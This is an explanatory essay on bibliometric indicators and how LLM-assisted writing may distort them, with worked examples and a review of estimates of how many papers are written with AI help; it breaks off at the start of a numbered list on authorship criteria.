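# Generative AI in scholarly writing and its effects on bibliometric measurement

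## What bibliometrics counts and what the counts are taken to show

Bibliometrics, often called scientometrics, is the quantitative study of science through records of publications and citations. A publication record is a database entry for one paper that gives its title, its authors and their addresses, the journal, the year, the document type and, in most databases, the references. Universities, funders and governments use counts from these records to compare researchers, departments, journals and countries. Larivière points out in *Generative AI, research evaluation and scholarly communication* that most university rankings rely on these counts. Some institutions also pay cash for each publication. Since the end of 2022, programs that generate text have helped write a large share of new papers and have begun to suggest what those papers cite, which may change what the counts show.

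A reference is an entry in a paper's own list, and a citation is the same link counted in favour of the work it points to. When paper X lists paper Y, X has one more reference and Y has one more citation. An indicator is a number computed from such records and taken to stand for something else, such as output or influence. Its validity is the degree to which it measures what its users take it to measure. An accurate count can still have low validity. A database can count a researcher's papers without a mistake, for example, and the total can still be a poor guide to how much that researcher found out. Citation counts also can't be checked in the usual way, by repeating the measurement. Two referees can read a manuscript independently and an editor can compare their verdicts, but nobody can make the literature cite a paper a second time. *Citations versus expert opinions* (2020) therefore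 rejects the notion of reliability for citation counts.

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text and produce text on request. Lepori, Andersen and Donnay (2025), in *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics*, describe the basic operation as returning a probable sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) for a given input. The model generates one token at a time and adds each to the input for the next. When an author asks it to polish a paragraph, it generates a new paragraph that is probable given the old one and the instruction, so words it tends to use can replace the author's. When an author asks for sources and the model has no search tool, it generates references the same way, from names, title words and journals that tend to occur together. A reference may match a real paper, get some details of one wrong, or match nothing.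 Many current chatbots first query a search engine or a database and write from the results. The sources they cite then mostly exist, and the search ranking affects which ones they cite.

### The main indicators on one small dataset

Suppose a researcher published five articles in 2023 and 2024, and other papers cited them 36 times, all in 2025. The researcher, the papers and the field averages are invented.

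| Paper | Field and year | Authors | Citations | Average citations in that field and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Biochemistry, 2023 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| B | Biochemistry, 2024 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| C | Biochemistry, 2023 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| D | Mathematics, 2023 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| E | Mathematics, 2024 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The simplest indicator is the publication count. Full counting gives every author one whole paper, so the researcher has 5. Fractional counting divides each paper among its authors:

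fractional count = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/1 + 1/5 + 1/2 = 2.45

Credit for a paper can be divided among universities or countries in several ways. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, give the example of a paper with nine authors at one organisation and a tenth at another. Splitting credit by organisation gives each half a paper, while splitting it by author gives them 0.9 and 0.1, which is probably closer to what each contributed. Some analysts credit only the first author, which doesn't work in fields that list authors alphabetically.

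The h-index combines paper and citation counts in one number. The physicist Jorge Hirsch defined it in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005). A scientist has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the others have no more than h each. For example, a scientist whose five papers have 20, 9, 4, 3 and 0 citations has an h-index of 3, because three papers have at least 3 citations each but there are not four with at least 4. Hirsch argued that h avoids the defects of other single-number measures. A few highly cited papers can inflate total citations, the average per paper penalizes people who publish a lot, and a count of papers above some citation threshold depends on an arbitrary threshold.

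Ten more citations to paper A would leave the researcher's h-index at 3, but one more to paper D would raise it to 4. Hirsch acknowledged that a single number gives only a rough picture, that large collaborations raise h, and that values differ between fields. The highest he found was 110 among physicists and 191 in the life sciences. He also argued that self-citations, in which the citing and cited papers share an author, affect h less than they affect total citations. That is true of most self-citations, but a single one to paper D would increase the researcher's total by 3% and the h-index by a third. Hirsch recognized that anyone trying to raise their h would target their papers just below the threshold.

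The journal impact factor describes a journal, not a person. According to Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026), the formula is:

2025 impact factor = citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024 ÷ number of articles and reviews it published in 2023 and 2024

Suppose that all five papers appeared in one multidisciplinary journal, which published nothing else in those years but an editorial that drew 4 citations. The journal's impact factor is (36 + 4) ÷ 5 = 8.0, because the editorial's citations count in the numerator but the editorial itself does not count in the denominator. Without those citations, the impact factor would be 7.2. Waltman (2015) therefore warns, in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*, that the impact factor is not quite the average number of citations per paper that people suppose it to be. Since 2025,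 Clarivate has also excluded citations to and from retracted papers from the numerator, while still counting the retracted papers in the denominator. If the journal retracted paper B, its impact factor would fall to (40 − 9) ÷ 5 = 6.2.

Even a clean average would reveal little about any one paper, because a few papers receive most of the citations. Typically, according to Waltman, 20% of a journal's papers receive 60% of its citations. In the example, paper A has 20 of the 36 citations, and three of the five papers fall well below the journal's figure.

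Comparing raw citations across fields misleads for another reason: biochemists cite far more than mathematicians do. Waltman puts the difference in citations per paper at about a factor of ten. Field normalisation divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type, and the indicator is the mean of the results. *Towards a new crown indicator* (2010) gives the formula, with c for a paper's actual citations, e for the expected number and n for the number of papers:

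mean normalised citation score = (1/n) × (c₁/e₁ + c₂/e₂ + … + cₙ/eₙ)

For the five papers the ratios are 2.0, 1.5, 0.4, 1.5 and 0, and their mean is 1.08, or 8% above the world average. Paper D, with three citations, now scores well above paper C, with four. The same kind of score is called "category normalized citation impact" in Clarivate's commercial product InCites and "field weighted citation impact" in Elsevier's Scopus and SciVal. An older version divided total citations by total expected citations, which here gives 36 ÷ 29 = 1.24. Most researchers now prefer the mean of the ratios because the older version lets papers from heavily citing fields dominate the result.

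The counting method and the definition of a field can each change whether a record scores above or below the world average. Under fractional counting, which weights each ratio by the researcher's share of the paper, the score here becomes 2.075 ÷ 2.45 = 0.85, which is below average instead of above it. Waltman and van Eck argue that only fractional counting normalises properly. Full counting counts a co-authored paper once for every co-author, so fields where such papers attract extra citations average above 1. Analysts commonly assign papers to fields by journal, using the roughly 250 subject categories of the Web of Science. That would put all five papers into one field, and the calculation would no longer correct for the difference between biochemistry and mathematics.

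### Where the records come from

Every number above also depends on which papers a database covers. The Web of Science, which Clarivate owns, and Scopus, which Elsevier launched in 2004, are the two large curated indexes, meaning that they select the journals they cover. Zhang Nan (2026), in *China Science Daily*, reported that the 2026 edition of the Journal Citation Reports, which draws on the Web of Science, covers 22,643 journals. Indexes also remove journals. Clarivate removed the medical journal Cureus, part of Springer Nature, from the Web of Science, and the journal has had to explain to its authors why this happened and that it can reapply in October 2027.

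Inclusive indexes take in nearly everything they can find. Google Scholar, which also began in 2004, crawls the web for anything that looks scholarly, including theses, preprints and technical reports. One estimate in Waltman's review put it at 160 to 165 million documents by 2015, though Google publishes no list of what it covers. OpenAlex, a free and open database, began in 2022 after Microsoft closed a similar service. Much of its material comes from Crossref, a registry where publishers deposit a paper's title, authors and often its reference list to get a permanent identifier (a DOI). Publishers are responsible for the accuracy of what they deposit.

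Curated indexes lean towards English and journals, so they miss much of the humanities and social sciences, where scholars write books and publish in national languages. More inclusive indexes cover that work better but also let in material that isn't genuine scholarship. In 2010 the computer scientist Cyril Labbé invented a researcher named Ike Antkare, used a program to generate about a hundred nonsense papers that cited one another, and put them on a website. Google Scholar indexed them, giving Antkare an h-index of 94. Waltman lists this among several such demonstrations. *On the Vulnerability of Citation Metrics* (Smarsly, 2026) still describes Google Scholar as broad in coverage and comparatively limited in curation.

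The choice of database matters more for smaller units of analysis. Country rankings are almost the same in the Web of Science and Scopus, but results for single journals or institutions can differ considerably, and results for individual researchers may differ even more.

### Why authors cite

All citation indicators need an account of what a citation is, and most citation counting relies on the one developed by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. He argued that scientists who publish a finding give it away and keep only the recognition they receive when others name them as its source. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), he wrote that references have two functions. They guide readers to sources, and they openly acknowledge intellectual debts, which is the only way to settle them. On this account, which the literature calls normative, the total number of acknowledgements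 measures influence. Clarivate assumes this account without arguing for it when its guide explains why the impact factor counts citations to every type of document: "Each cited reference to a scholarly publication is an acknowledgement of influence."

Constructivist sociologists replied that authors cite in order to persuade. They choose works that support their claims, pass over contrary results and cite well-known names to borrow their standing. On this view, a much-cited paper is one that many people have found useful for supporting their arguments, whether or not they learned anything from it. The same entry in a reference list can be there to give credit or to persuade. *Citation concept analysis (CCA)* (2019) gives the example of Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book on scientific revolutions, which one author cites to credit Kuhn's idea and another cites because a likely reviewer admires Kuhn.

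The evidence does not settle the matter. *The Anna Karenina principle* (2011) lists three empirical studies that fit the normative account better than the constructivist one. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019), in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, reviewed 41 studies from 2006 to 2018 and concluded that authors cite for many scientific and non-scientific reasons, and that only a small percentage of citations mark an important influence. The estimates they report of how often citations are critical also differ widely. Human readers found 3.4% critical among 496 passages citing one management paper, while a program classified 30% of 345 passages from IEEE engineering journals as criticism. Engineers may be more critical, or the program may have sorted passages differently from the readers. In either case, a plain citation count adds praise, criticism and courtesy together.

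Jeppe Nicolaisen argued that citing should stay mostly honest because reference lists are public, and authors who cite carelessly or deceitfully risk being exposed by colleagues whose respect they want. The idea is plausible, but nobody had formally tested it by 2017, according to *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications*.

Users of citation counts and their critics disagree about whether differences in authors' motives for citing average out. Eugene Garfield, who created the citation index behind the Web of Science, thought that methodological adjustments could deal with the complications. Large counts average out motives that vary at random, but they only reinforce a shared bias towards famous authors and already cited work. Both theories assume that a person chose the reference, whether to acknowledge an intellectual debt or to win an argument, and nobody had reason to doubt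 this.

### What an indicator assumes

Put together, the definitions, databases and theories come down to five premises. Not every indicator needs all of them, but each needs some.

1. The named authors did the work.
2. A paper costs enough effort for the number of papers to mean something.
3. The text reflects its authors.
4. A reference points to a real work that the author chose.
5. Errors stay roughly constant across years and fields.

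Bylines were an unreliable record of who contributed to a paper long before LLMs. Gift, or honorary, authorship means naming someone who contributed little, often a head of department or a useful friend. Joseph Wislar and colleagues surveyed corresponding authors about articles published in six leading medical journals in 2008. They found that 17.6% of the articles had honorary authors and 7.9% had ghost authors, who contributed but were not named. Both figures depend on what respondents were willing to admit, so the true rates may be higher. Fractional counting doesn't correct for gift authorship, since it gives honorary authors an equal share of the credit.

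To make money, paper mills and predatory publishers had already weakened the link between papers and effort. Paper mills sell finished manuscripts or places in their author lists. In *Science* in 2013, the journalist Mara Hvistendahl described a thriving market of this sort in China. Predatory publishers charge authors a fee and check little or nothing. Larivière shows that some of them made their journals look busy by copying papers from legitimate journals and altering them slightly with crude software, which produced an author named "parliamentarian" and an affiliation at "urban center university". Papers in such journals can still help their named authors' careers. Smarsly cites a Turkish analysis in which 96% of the papers in so-called questionable journals had gone into promotion files.

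The least disputed premise was that a text reflects its authors, although translators and language editors had always complicated it. Bibliometricians rely on this premise when they map research topics by the words that occur together in papers. Lepori and colleagues stress how far the field has trusted these word patterns to be stable.

In *Read before you cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury noticed that the same misprints recur in reference lists across many papers, as they would if authors copied entries from one another. From a model of that copying, they estimated that only about a fifth of citers had read the original. An author may read a paper and still copy someone else's entry for it, so copying doesn't prove that the author hadn't read the paper. But the misprints do show that many references came from other papers' lists. Copying could not easily produce a reference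 to a paper that doesn't exist. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo looked for such references in conference papers from before and after the arrival of LLMs.

Self-citation also strains the premise. The cited work is real and the author chose it, but perhaps for its effect on the count. The distortion is very small for whole countries but can be large for individuals. One study in Waltman's review found that each self-citation was associated with 3.65 further citations from other people, as if it advertised the author's work. An earlier study with less data found no strong sign of this, and researchers who cite themselves a lot may simply have more work worth citing.

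The premise about errors matters most, because indicators are nearly always comparisons, yet it gets the least attention. Steady errors do little harm. If careless references added a tenth to every 2023 biochemistry citation count, paper A would go from 20 citations to 22, its field average would go from 10 to 11, and its normalised score would stay at 2.0. If the extra citations all went to papers that already had many, the average would still rise to 11, but paper C would still have 4 citations and its score would fall from 0.40 to 0.36, although nobody's opinion of it had changed. The h-index is not adjusted for the field average, so it would drift in both cases.

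Even before 2022, the errors varied somewhat over time. Researchers had documented wrong citation links in the Web of Science, duplicate records in Scopus and phantom entries in Google Scholar. The databases also kept growing. The Web of Science added books and later an index of regional and emerging journals, and Google Scholar filled its gaps so quickly that Waltman thought earlier studies of its coverage might no longer apply. A researcher's citation count could rise in those years simply because the database covered more sources.

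## Measuring how much scholarly text is written with AI

Of the five premises, the easiest to check on a large scale is that a text reflects its authors, because LLMs overuse certain words and databases hold millions of papers in which those words can be counted. The share of papers that have passed through an LLM also affects how well the other premises can be tested. If it were a tenth, an analyst could compare those papers with the rest to see whether they cite differently or come out faster, but if it were nine tenths, few papers would be left for comparison.

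### Degrees of assistance

LLM-assisted text is text that an LLM drafted, rewrote or edited to any degree, with human authors still named. An author might write a paper in Portuguese and have an LLM translate it, write in English and ask for grammar corrections, or supply an outline and some results and keep the paragraphs that come back. A few people let the LLM write the whole paper. A university that counts papers to measure work can ignore translation and grammar correction, but it ought to care about papers written entirely by an LLM.

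No current method can separate papers that an LLM generated from those it only polished. Andrew Gray of University College London told *China Science Daily* that the two kinds of paper have much the same textual features, which makes it hard for journals to screen out bad papers (Wang Fang, 2026). Kousha and Thelwall (2025) add in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* that authors may simply have picked up the style of LLM text.

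Studies also disagree on how much each kind of use changes a text. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an LLM proofread abstracts, which raised their estimate of LLM-modified text by only about one percentage point. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, found that the light polishing his editing prompt produced could not account for the new vocabulary in Korean abstracts, even if every author had used it. But in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) examined 392 papers whose authors disclosed LLM use, nearly always for grammar, clarity or language editing, and found typical LLM words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the normal rate. Perhaps what authors call language editing is often closer to rewriting.

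### Four ways to estimate the share

The simplest method is to ask researchers. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) lists ten surveys. In 2023, about a fifth to a quarter of respondents used LLMs on their manuscripts. In spring 2024, 28% of 5,229 researchers had used an LLM to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. By mid-2025, more than 70% of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley used LLMs for writing assistance, though at most 557 people answered that question. In a larger survey from March 2026, summarised by the Japanese portal BioMed Circus, 44.6% of 10,480 researchers always or almost always used AI to polish and edit papers.

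Surveys are the only method that lets researchers ask authors directly what the LLM did. Survey estimates depend on respondents resembling non-respondents and answering honestly, and some may not want to admit to using an LLM. Surveys also measure the share of people who use LLMs, whereas bibliometrics is concerned with the share of papers. The share of papers can be higher, because a paper with six authors is LLM-assisted if any one of them used an LLM.

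AI-text detectors classify one text at a time. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, tested seven that were widely used in the early days of ChatGPT. They were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders but classified more than half of the English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Asking ChatGPT to rewrite its own college admission essays in more literary language cut the detection rate from as much as 100% to at most 13%. Adding up a detector's classifications to estimate the AI-written share of a collection also worked poorly. On scientific text with a known proportion of LLM-written sentences, two of the detectors gave almost the same estimate whatever the true proportion was. Newer detectors may well be better, but their users still have to assume that the error rates measured on test essays hold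 for real papers.

Mixture models skip the single paper and estimate the share for a whole collection. Suppose a word appears in 1% of sentences that people write and in 5% of sentences that an LLM writes. If it appears in 2% of the sentences published this month, a quarter of them came from the LLM, because a mixture of three parts human text and one part LLM text gives 2%. In general, with q for the observed frequency and β for the share of LLM text:

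q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_LLM

Liang and colleagues used the full vocabulary at once to estimate the share of LLM text, choosing the share that made the observed sentences most probable. They took p_human from 2020 papers. To get p_LLM, they had an LLM outline human-written paragraphs and then expand the outlines into full paragraphs, which keeps the content roughly constant. On test mixtures with up to 25% LLM text, their estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the true share.

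The weak point of mixture models is p_LLM, the assumed word frequencies in LLM text, because nobody knows which models and prompts scientists use. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two teams applied these models to the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 and estimated LLM use at 18% and 35%. Liang's team got the lower figure using abstracts that an LLM wrote from an outline, while Geng and Trotta got the higher one using abstracts that an LLM revised. Revised text probably contains fewer of the words LLMs overuse, so a larger share of it is needed to explain the same rise in those words.

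The excess vocabulary method estimates LLM use without a sample of LLM-written text. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, based it on excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. They calculated how often each word appeared each year in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts in PubMed, then extrapolated the 2021–2022 trend to get an expected frequency for 2024. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, so at least 5.2% of abstracts had been processed with an LLM, assuming nothing else changed how people write.

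New words also enter science for ordinary reasons, as "zika" did in 2017. The excess words during the pandemic were nearly all about content ("respiratory", "remdesivir"), while those of 2024 were nearly all style words, two thirds of them verbs. Kobak and colleagues identified 379 of these style words, now usually called marker words. A set of rare ones and a set of ten common ones, such as "crucial" and "notably", gave almost the same excess, with an average of 13.5% across the two sets. For comparison, four words that nearly any COVID paper would contain had an excess of 6.9% at their peak in 2021.

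### From a word's frequency to a share of papers

Excess vocabulary gives a floor, and the floor can be far below the truth, because many assisted abstracts don't contain the word in question. Holzwarth and colleagues raise it with the mixing equation above, where β is now the share of papers written with some help from an LLM and q the share of papers that contain the word at least once. Solving for β gives:

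β = (q − p_human) ÷ (p_LLM − p_human)

The pre-LLM trend supplies p_human, but p_LLM is unknown. It is a proportion, though, so it can't exceed 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as it can be and therefore β as small as it can be:

β ≥ (q − p_human) ÷ (1 − p_human)

Dividing by 1 − p_human, which is at most 1, never lowers the result, so the new bound is at least as high as the gap q − p_human that Kobak and colleagues used.

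Their example is the word "these", which appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33%. The difference implies that LLMs were used on at least 17% of abstracts. The new bound divides that difference by the share expected to lack the word, which gives at least 25% (0.17 ÷ 0.67). Of every 100 abstracts, 67 would have lacked "these", and 17 of those now have it. Even if LLMs added the word every time, they must have worked on a quarter of the 67, and presumably on a quarter of the other 33, where the word would have appeared anyway.

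That last step assumes that authors who use LLMs would otherwise have used the word as often as everyone else. For marker words in general, this isn't quite true. In 2022, before LLMs, at least one word from a fixed set of markers appeared in 92% of papers from countries where most people speak English natively, against 79% of papers from other countries, and the other countries have since taken up LLMs more. If LLM users would rarely have written these words themselves, the new bound is too high, although the plain gap still holds. Based on the country figures, the error seems to be several percentage points. For 2025 the method gives 37% for the mostly native English-speaking countries and 72% for the others. Weighted by their numbers of papers, these average about 61%, but the same word set applied to all papers together gives 68%. The weights cover all years since 2017, which may explain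 some of the difference.

To turn a floor into an estimate, Holzwarth and colleagues count papers that contain any word from a large set. The 200 rarest marker words give a floor of only 11% for abstracts in December 2025, because many assisted abstracts contain none of them. Adding more common words brings the floor closer to the true share by pushing p_LLM towards 1, the value the formula assumes. But it also pushes p_human towards 1, so almost every paper would contain a marker word even without AI. The team tried a range of sets, discarded those with a standard error above 2.5 points, and used the highest remaining floor as their estimate of the true share.

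They checked the procedure on simulated papers with a known share of LLM use, and its estimates were never off by more than two percentage points. However, the simulation took its human word frequencies from simulated pre-LLM papers whose authors never changed their writing habits. It therefore tested the arithmetic but not whether the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicts how people would have written in 2025 without LLMs.

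### Nine in ten biomedical papers

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to PubMed Central, the open-access archive of the US National Library of Medicine. They kept English papers dated 2017 or later that had an introduction, methods, results and discussion, which left 1,194,287 of 7.1 million records. They estimated that some of the text was written with LLM assistance in 19% of papers from 2023, 52% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. The estimate for December 2025 was 89%, with a standard error of three percentage points.

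A marker word is more likely to appear in a longer section, so the analysis was also run on random 255-word passages, about the length of an abstract.

| Part of the paper | Whole part, December 2025 | Random 255 words, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 89% | 40% |

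The last row shows that "89% of papers" is a poor guide to the amount of LLM text. By the same method, a random passage from a random paper has a 40% chance of showing LLM assistance. LLM assistance is least common in the methods section, where authors mostly report what they did, and most common in the discussion.

The differences between countries are larger. South Korea has the highest estimate for 2025, at 85%, followed by China (82%) and Taiwan (80%). The United States is at 39%, and the UK is at 28%, the lowest of the twenty countries with the most papers. Part of this gap is surely real, because LLMs help most when people find it hard to write in English. But Kobak and colleagues suggested that, in their own country figures, native speakers may use LLMs as much as others and be better at noticing and deleting the odd words LLMs produce.

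The formula also works badly where marker words were already common. About 97% of American papers in 2025 contained at least one, and the estimate of 39% implies that about 95% would have done so without AI. That baseline cannot be observed, and if it were 96%, the estimate would be 25%.

*AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists...* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) applies Liang's mixture model to two million papers from the same archive and finds a much smaller gap in the same direction. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of AI-generated sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. The 2021 values can't reflect ChatGPT use, so they show roughly how much AI text the method reports when there is none.

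### Why earlier estimates were lower

Dmitry Kobak, who worked on both the 13.5% and 89% estimates, told Wang that he first suspected a mistake in the new calculation. Most of the published figures are compatible, though, because they measure different things.

| Source | Text and period | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts, September 2024 | Sentences an LLM substantially changed | 22.5% |
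| Liang and colleagues | Mathematics abstracts, September 2024 | Sentences an LLM substantially changed | 7.7% |
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Abstracts, as a floor | 13.5% |
| Kousha and Thelwall | PubMed Central, 2024 | Papers with some form of "underscore" | 20%, from 3.6% in 2022 |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy, full text, 2025 | Papers | 54% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Abstracts | 31% |
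| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical full text, 2024 | Papers | 52% |

Kobak's team reported a plain gap. The new method gives an estimated share of 31% for 2024 abstracts, and 52% when the rest of the paper is included. Most of the remaining difference between 52% and 89% comes from another year passing.

The mixture estimates are lower because they count sentences rather than papers. If an LLM writes two fifths of the text in half of all papers, 20% of sentences are LLM-written and 50% of papers are LLM-assisted. Liang and colleagues also aimed to measure only substantial changes, and their data ended in September 2024. Their sample included journals such as *Nature*, where the estimate for abstracts was 8.9%.

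Kousha and Thelwall tracked twelve terms in six databases but didn't estimate the share of papers written with AI. The rise of "underscore" alone, from 3.6% to 20% of papers, would put the lower bound on that share at about 16%. Between 2022 and 2024, the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" within papers rose from 0.03 to 0.45. This result is more telling, because a program that often produces both words would cause such a rise and a fashion for one word would not.

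In a 2026 study of 7.3 million articles from four publishers, Kyle Siler estimated the share for 2025 at 57%. He compared each article's number of marker words per thousand words with the pattern before 2022. Holzwarth and colleagues consider this estimate too low as well, because the method assumes that human and LLM texts never use marker words at the same rate, when in practice their rates overlap.

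### When human vocabulary changes too

All of these figures except the surveys depend on an assumption about how people would have written without LLMs, which nobody has been able to observe since November 2022. Lee tested the excess method on Korean abstracts by assuming an earlier release date for ChatGPT and looking for an excess in years when there could be none. The false excesses were 0.1 to 2.2 points for single words and at most 2.9 for sets of words, which is small compared with the effects after 2023. The results also depend heavily on the formula. For 2026, the same Korean abstracts give a floor of 16.1% with one word, a floor of 33.0% with a set of words, and an estimate of 72.1% with the method of Holzwarth and colleagues.

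Some of the excess may come from changes in subject matter. When Lee kept only the words that three LLMs had independently classified as stylistic, the excess fell from 33.0 to 14.7 points. But when he compared each 2026 abstract with the most similar older abstract from the same journal, the excess was still 34.1 points.

Saad and Ting tested the estimator on full astronomy papers, using ten words that LLMs should have no tendency to favour, such as "galaxy", "redshift" and "temperature". The estimate should have been zero, but it was 51%, higher than the 47% from the marker words. The estimate was too high because astronomy papers have grown longer, from a median body length of about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. A word that occurs on average once every 5,000 words would appear in about 59% of papers of the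 2015 length and 72% of papers of the 2025 length, even if astronomers wrote the same way. Extrapolating the earlier trend corrects for some of this increase, but evidently not enough.

This is a serious objection to the full-paper figure of 89%, which no one has tested on PubMed Central with neutral words. It does not apply to the estimates from random 255-word passages, because those passages are the same length in every year. In December 2025 the estimate for passages from discussion sections was 68%. If the assumed trend in human vocabulary is right, the share for whole papers should be at least about that high, because a paper with an assisted passage in its discussion counts as assisted.

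Saad and Ting's own model counts marker words in proportion to length and uses the papers with disclosed LLM use to learn what assisted text looks like. It needs its own assumption about the baseline, and they tried three. If the slow rise of marker words before 2020 continued, 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 were assisted, and if it stopped in 2020, about 80% were. The lowest estimate from any variant was 36%. For the first half of 2026 the main version gives 87%, close to the biomedical figure for a few months earlier, which came from a different method. That agreement is the best reason to think a figure near nine in ten is roughly right. The astronomy estimate still depends on the assumption that authors who disclose LLM use write like those who use LLMs without disclosing it. If those who disclose use marker words twice as heavily, the estimate for 2025 goes up by 22 points.

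The words that mark AI writing keep changing. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked 14,484 words across 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 surged, 199 declined (including "good" and "happen"), and 71 rose and then fell. "Delve", the most famous, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. By then, companies had released newer models and authors had learned to delete the word. Saad and Ting found "underscore" still rising in 2026, but the overall surplus of marker words in AI-assisted astronomy papers fell from 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 to 1.5 times in 2026. Lists of marker words therefore have "a short shelf life" (*How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, 2026).

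A fixed list of marker words underestimates AI assistance if authors remove the words or newer models stop producing them. This would make Holzwarth and colleagues' figures for 2025 too low, because they use the 2024 list. The list overestimates assistance if people start using the words unprompted, and researchers have already found LLM-favoured words becoming more common in unscripted speech. Holzwarth and colleagues expect such changes in human vocabulary to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing, and Lee provides some evidence for this in Korean. An older, plainer verb for "examine" appeared in 7.3% of abstracts with a rising marker word, against 12.7% of other abstracts. A program that rewrites a whole abstract would replace the older vocabulary, which words spreading one at a time from person to person would be unlikely to do.

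### What labelling errors do to comparisons

Researchers can estimate the share of AI-assisted papers in a collection without knowing which ones are assisted, but to compare assisted papers with others they need to label individual papers. Many researchers need such labels, including Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), who reported from three preprint repositories that LLM use speeds up manuscript output.

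A hypothetical detector catches 90% of AI-assisted papers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it is applied to 1,000 papers, 890 of which are assisted, it flags 801 assisted papers and misses 89. It also wrongly flags about 5 of the 110 unassisted papers and passes about 105. Of the roughly 194 papers labelled unassisted, 89 (46%) are therefore assisted, while 99% of the papers labelled assisted are labelled correctly.

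If assisted papers actually average 12 citations and unassisted ones 10, the group labelled assisted will average 11.99 and the group labelled unassisted 10.92. The measured difference is then 1.07 citations instead of 2, or 53% of the true difference. In general, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by the gap between the two groups' shares of assisted papers, here 99% minus 46%.

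The effect of a detector's errors changes as LLM use spreads. The table shows this for one detector, using the levels of LLM use that Holzwarth and colleagues estimated for full papers.

| Period | Papers assisted | Assisted among those labelled assisted | Assisted among those labelled unassisted | Measured difference as a share of the true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19% | 81% | 2% | 78% |
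| 2024 | 52% | 95% | 10% | 85% |
| 2025 | 77% | 98% | 26% | 72% |
| December 2025 | 89% | 99% | 46% | 53% |

A constant effect would thus seem to grow a little in 2024 and then fade. Someone who plotted it by year could easily conclude that LLMs had stopped mattering or that authors had learned to use them better.

This comparison assumes that the detector's errors are unrelated to citations. If it wrongly flags non-native speakers' writing as AI-generated more often, as the detectors Liang tested did, then part of the measured difference is a difference between countries, and the result can be too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

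### The shrinking comparison group

A better detector would solve part of the problem. If it caught 99% of assisted papers and wrongly flagged 5% of unassisted ones, only 8% of the papers it labelled unassisted would be assisted. But the 110 unassisted papers would still be atypical, because they come disproportionately from English-speaking countries. Liu and colleagues found that AI-assisted writing had also grown less among researchers at highly ranked universities and among senior and highly cited corresponding authors. Those authors tended to collect more citations long before LLMs existed, so if unassisted papers turn out to be cited more, the difference may only reflect who still writes without an LLM.

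Some fields still have more text written without AI to use for comparison. Bekkerman and colleagues found that vocabulary changed least in mathematics. Researchers can also compare today's papers with those from before 2023, but the differences will include the effects of other changes since then, such as growing databases and longer papers.

Comparing each author's earlier and later papers avoids some of these difficulties by removing fixed differences between people, such as native language. Liu and colleagues did this for biomedical scientists who published in both 2021–2022 and 2023–2024. The method works only for people who published before LLMs were available, which excludes, for example, a doctoral student whose first paper came out in 2025.

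## Authorship and the disclosure of AI use

Authors know whether they used an LLM, so asking them could replace the uncertain labels that detectors produce. Many journals now ask authors to disclose this. How useful the answers are for bibliometrics depends on how honestly authors respond and how much of the disclosed information reaches databases.

An author is a person, or sometimes an organisation, named in the byline. A contributor is anyone who did part of the work, including people not named in the byline, such as a technician or a language editor. Authors thank these people and name their funders in the acknowledgements. In an AI-use statement, authors say whether they used AI and, ideally, what for. The statement may appear in the methods, the acknowledgements or its own section, but a few journals ask for it only in the submission form or cover letter, where readers don't see it.

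Databases reliably record authors' names and order, and usually their affiliations, but contributor roles and AI-use statements mostly appear only in the paper itself. The Web of Science has stored the text of acknowledgements since 2008, but only from papers that name a funder. For *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025; published in PNAS in 2026), He and Bu could take authors' countries for millions of papers directly from OpenAlex, but they had to download PDFs and search them for AI-use statements, which they did for 164,579 papers.

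### Why journals do not accept AI as an author

A few papers listed ChatGPT as an author soon after its release. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, said that AI cannot be an author and that authors must declare its use. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises publishers, took the same position that year.

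1. An author must contribute substantially to a work and must also be accountable for it.
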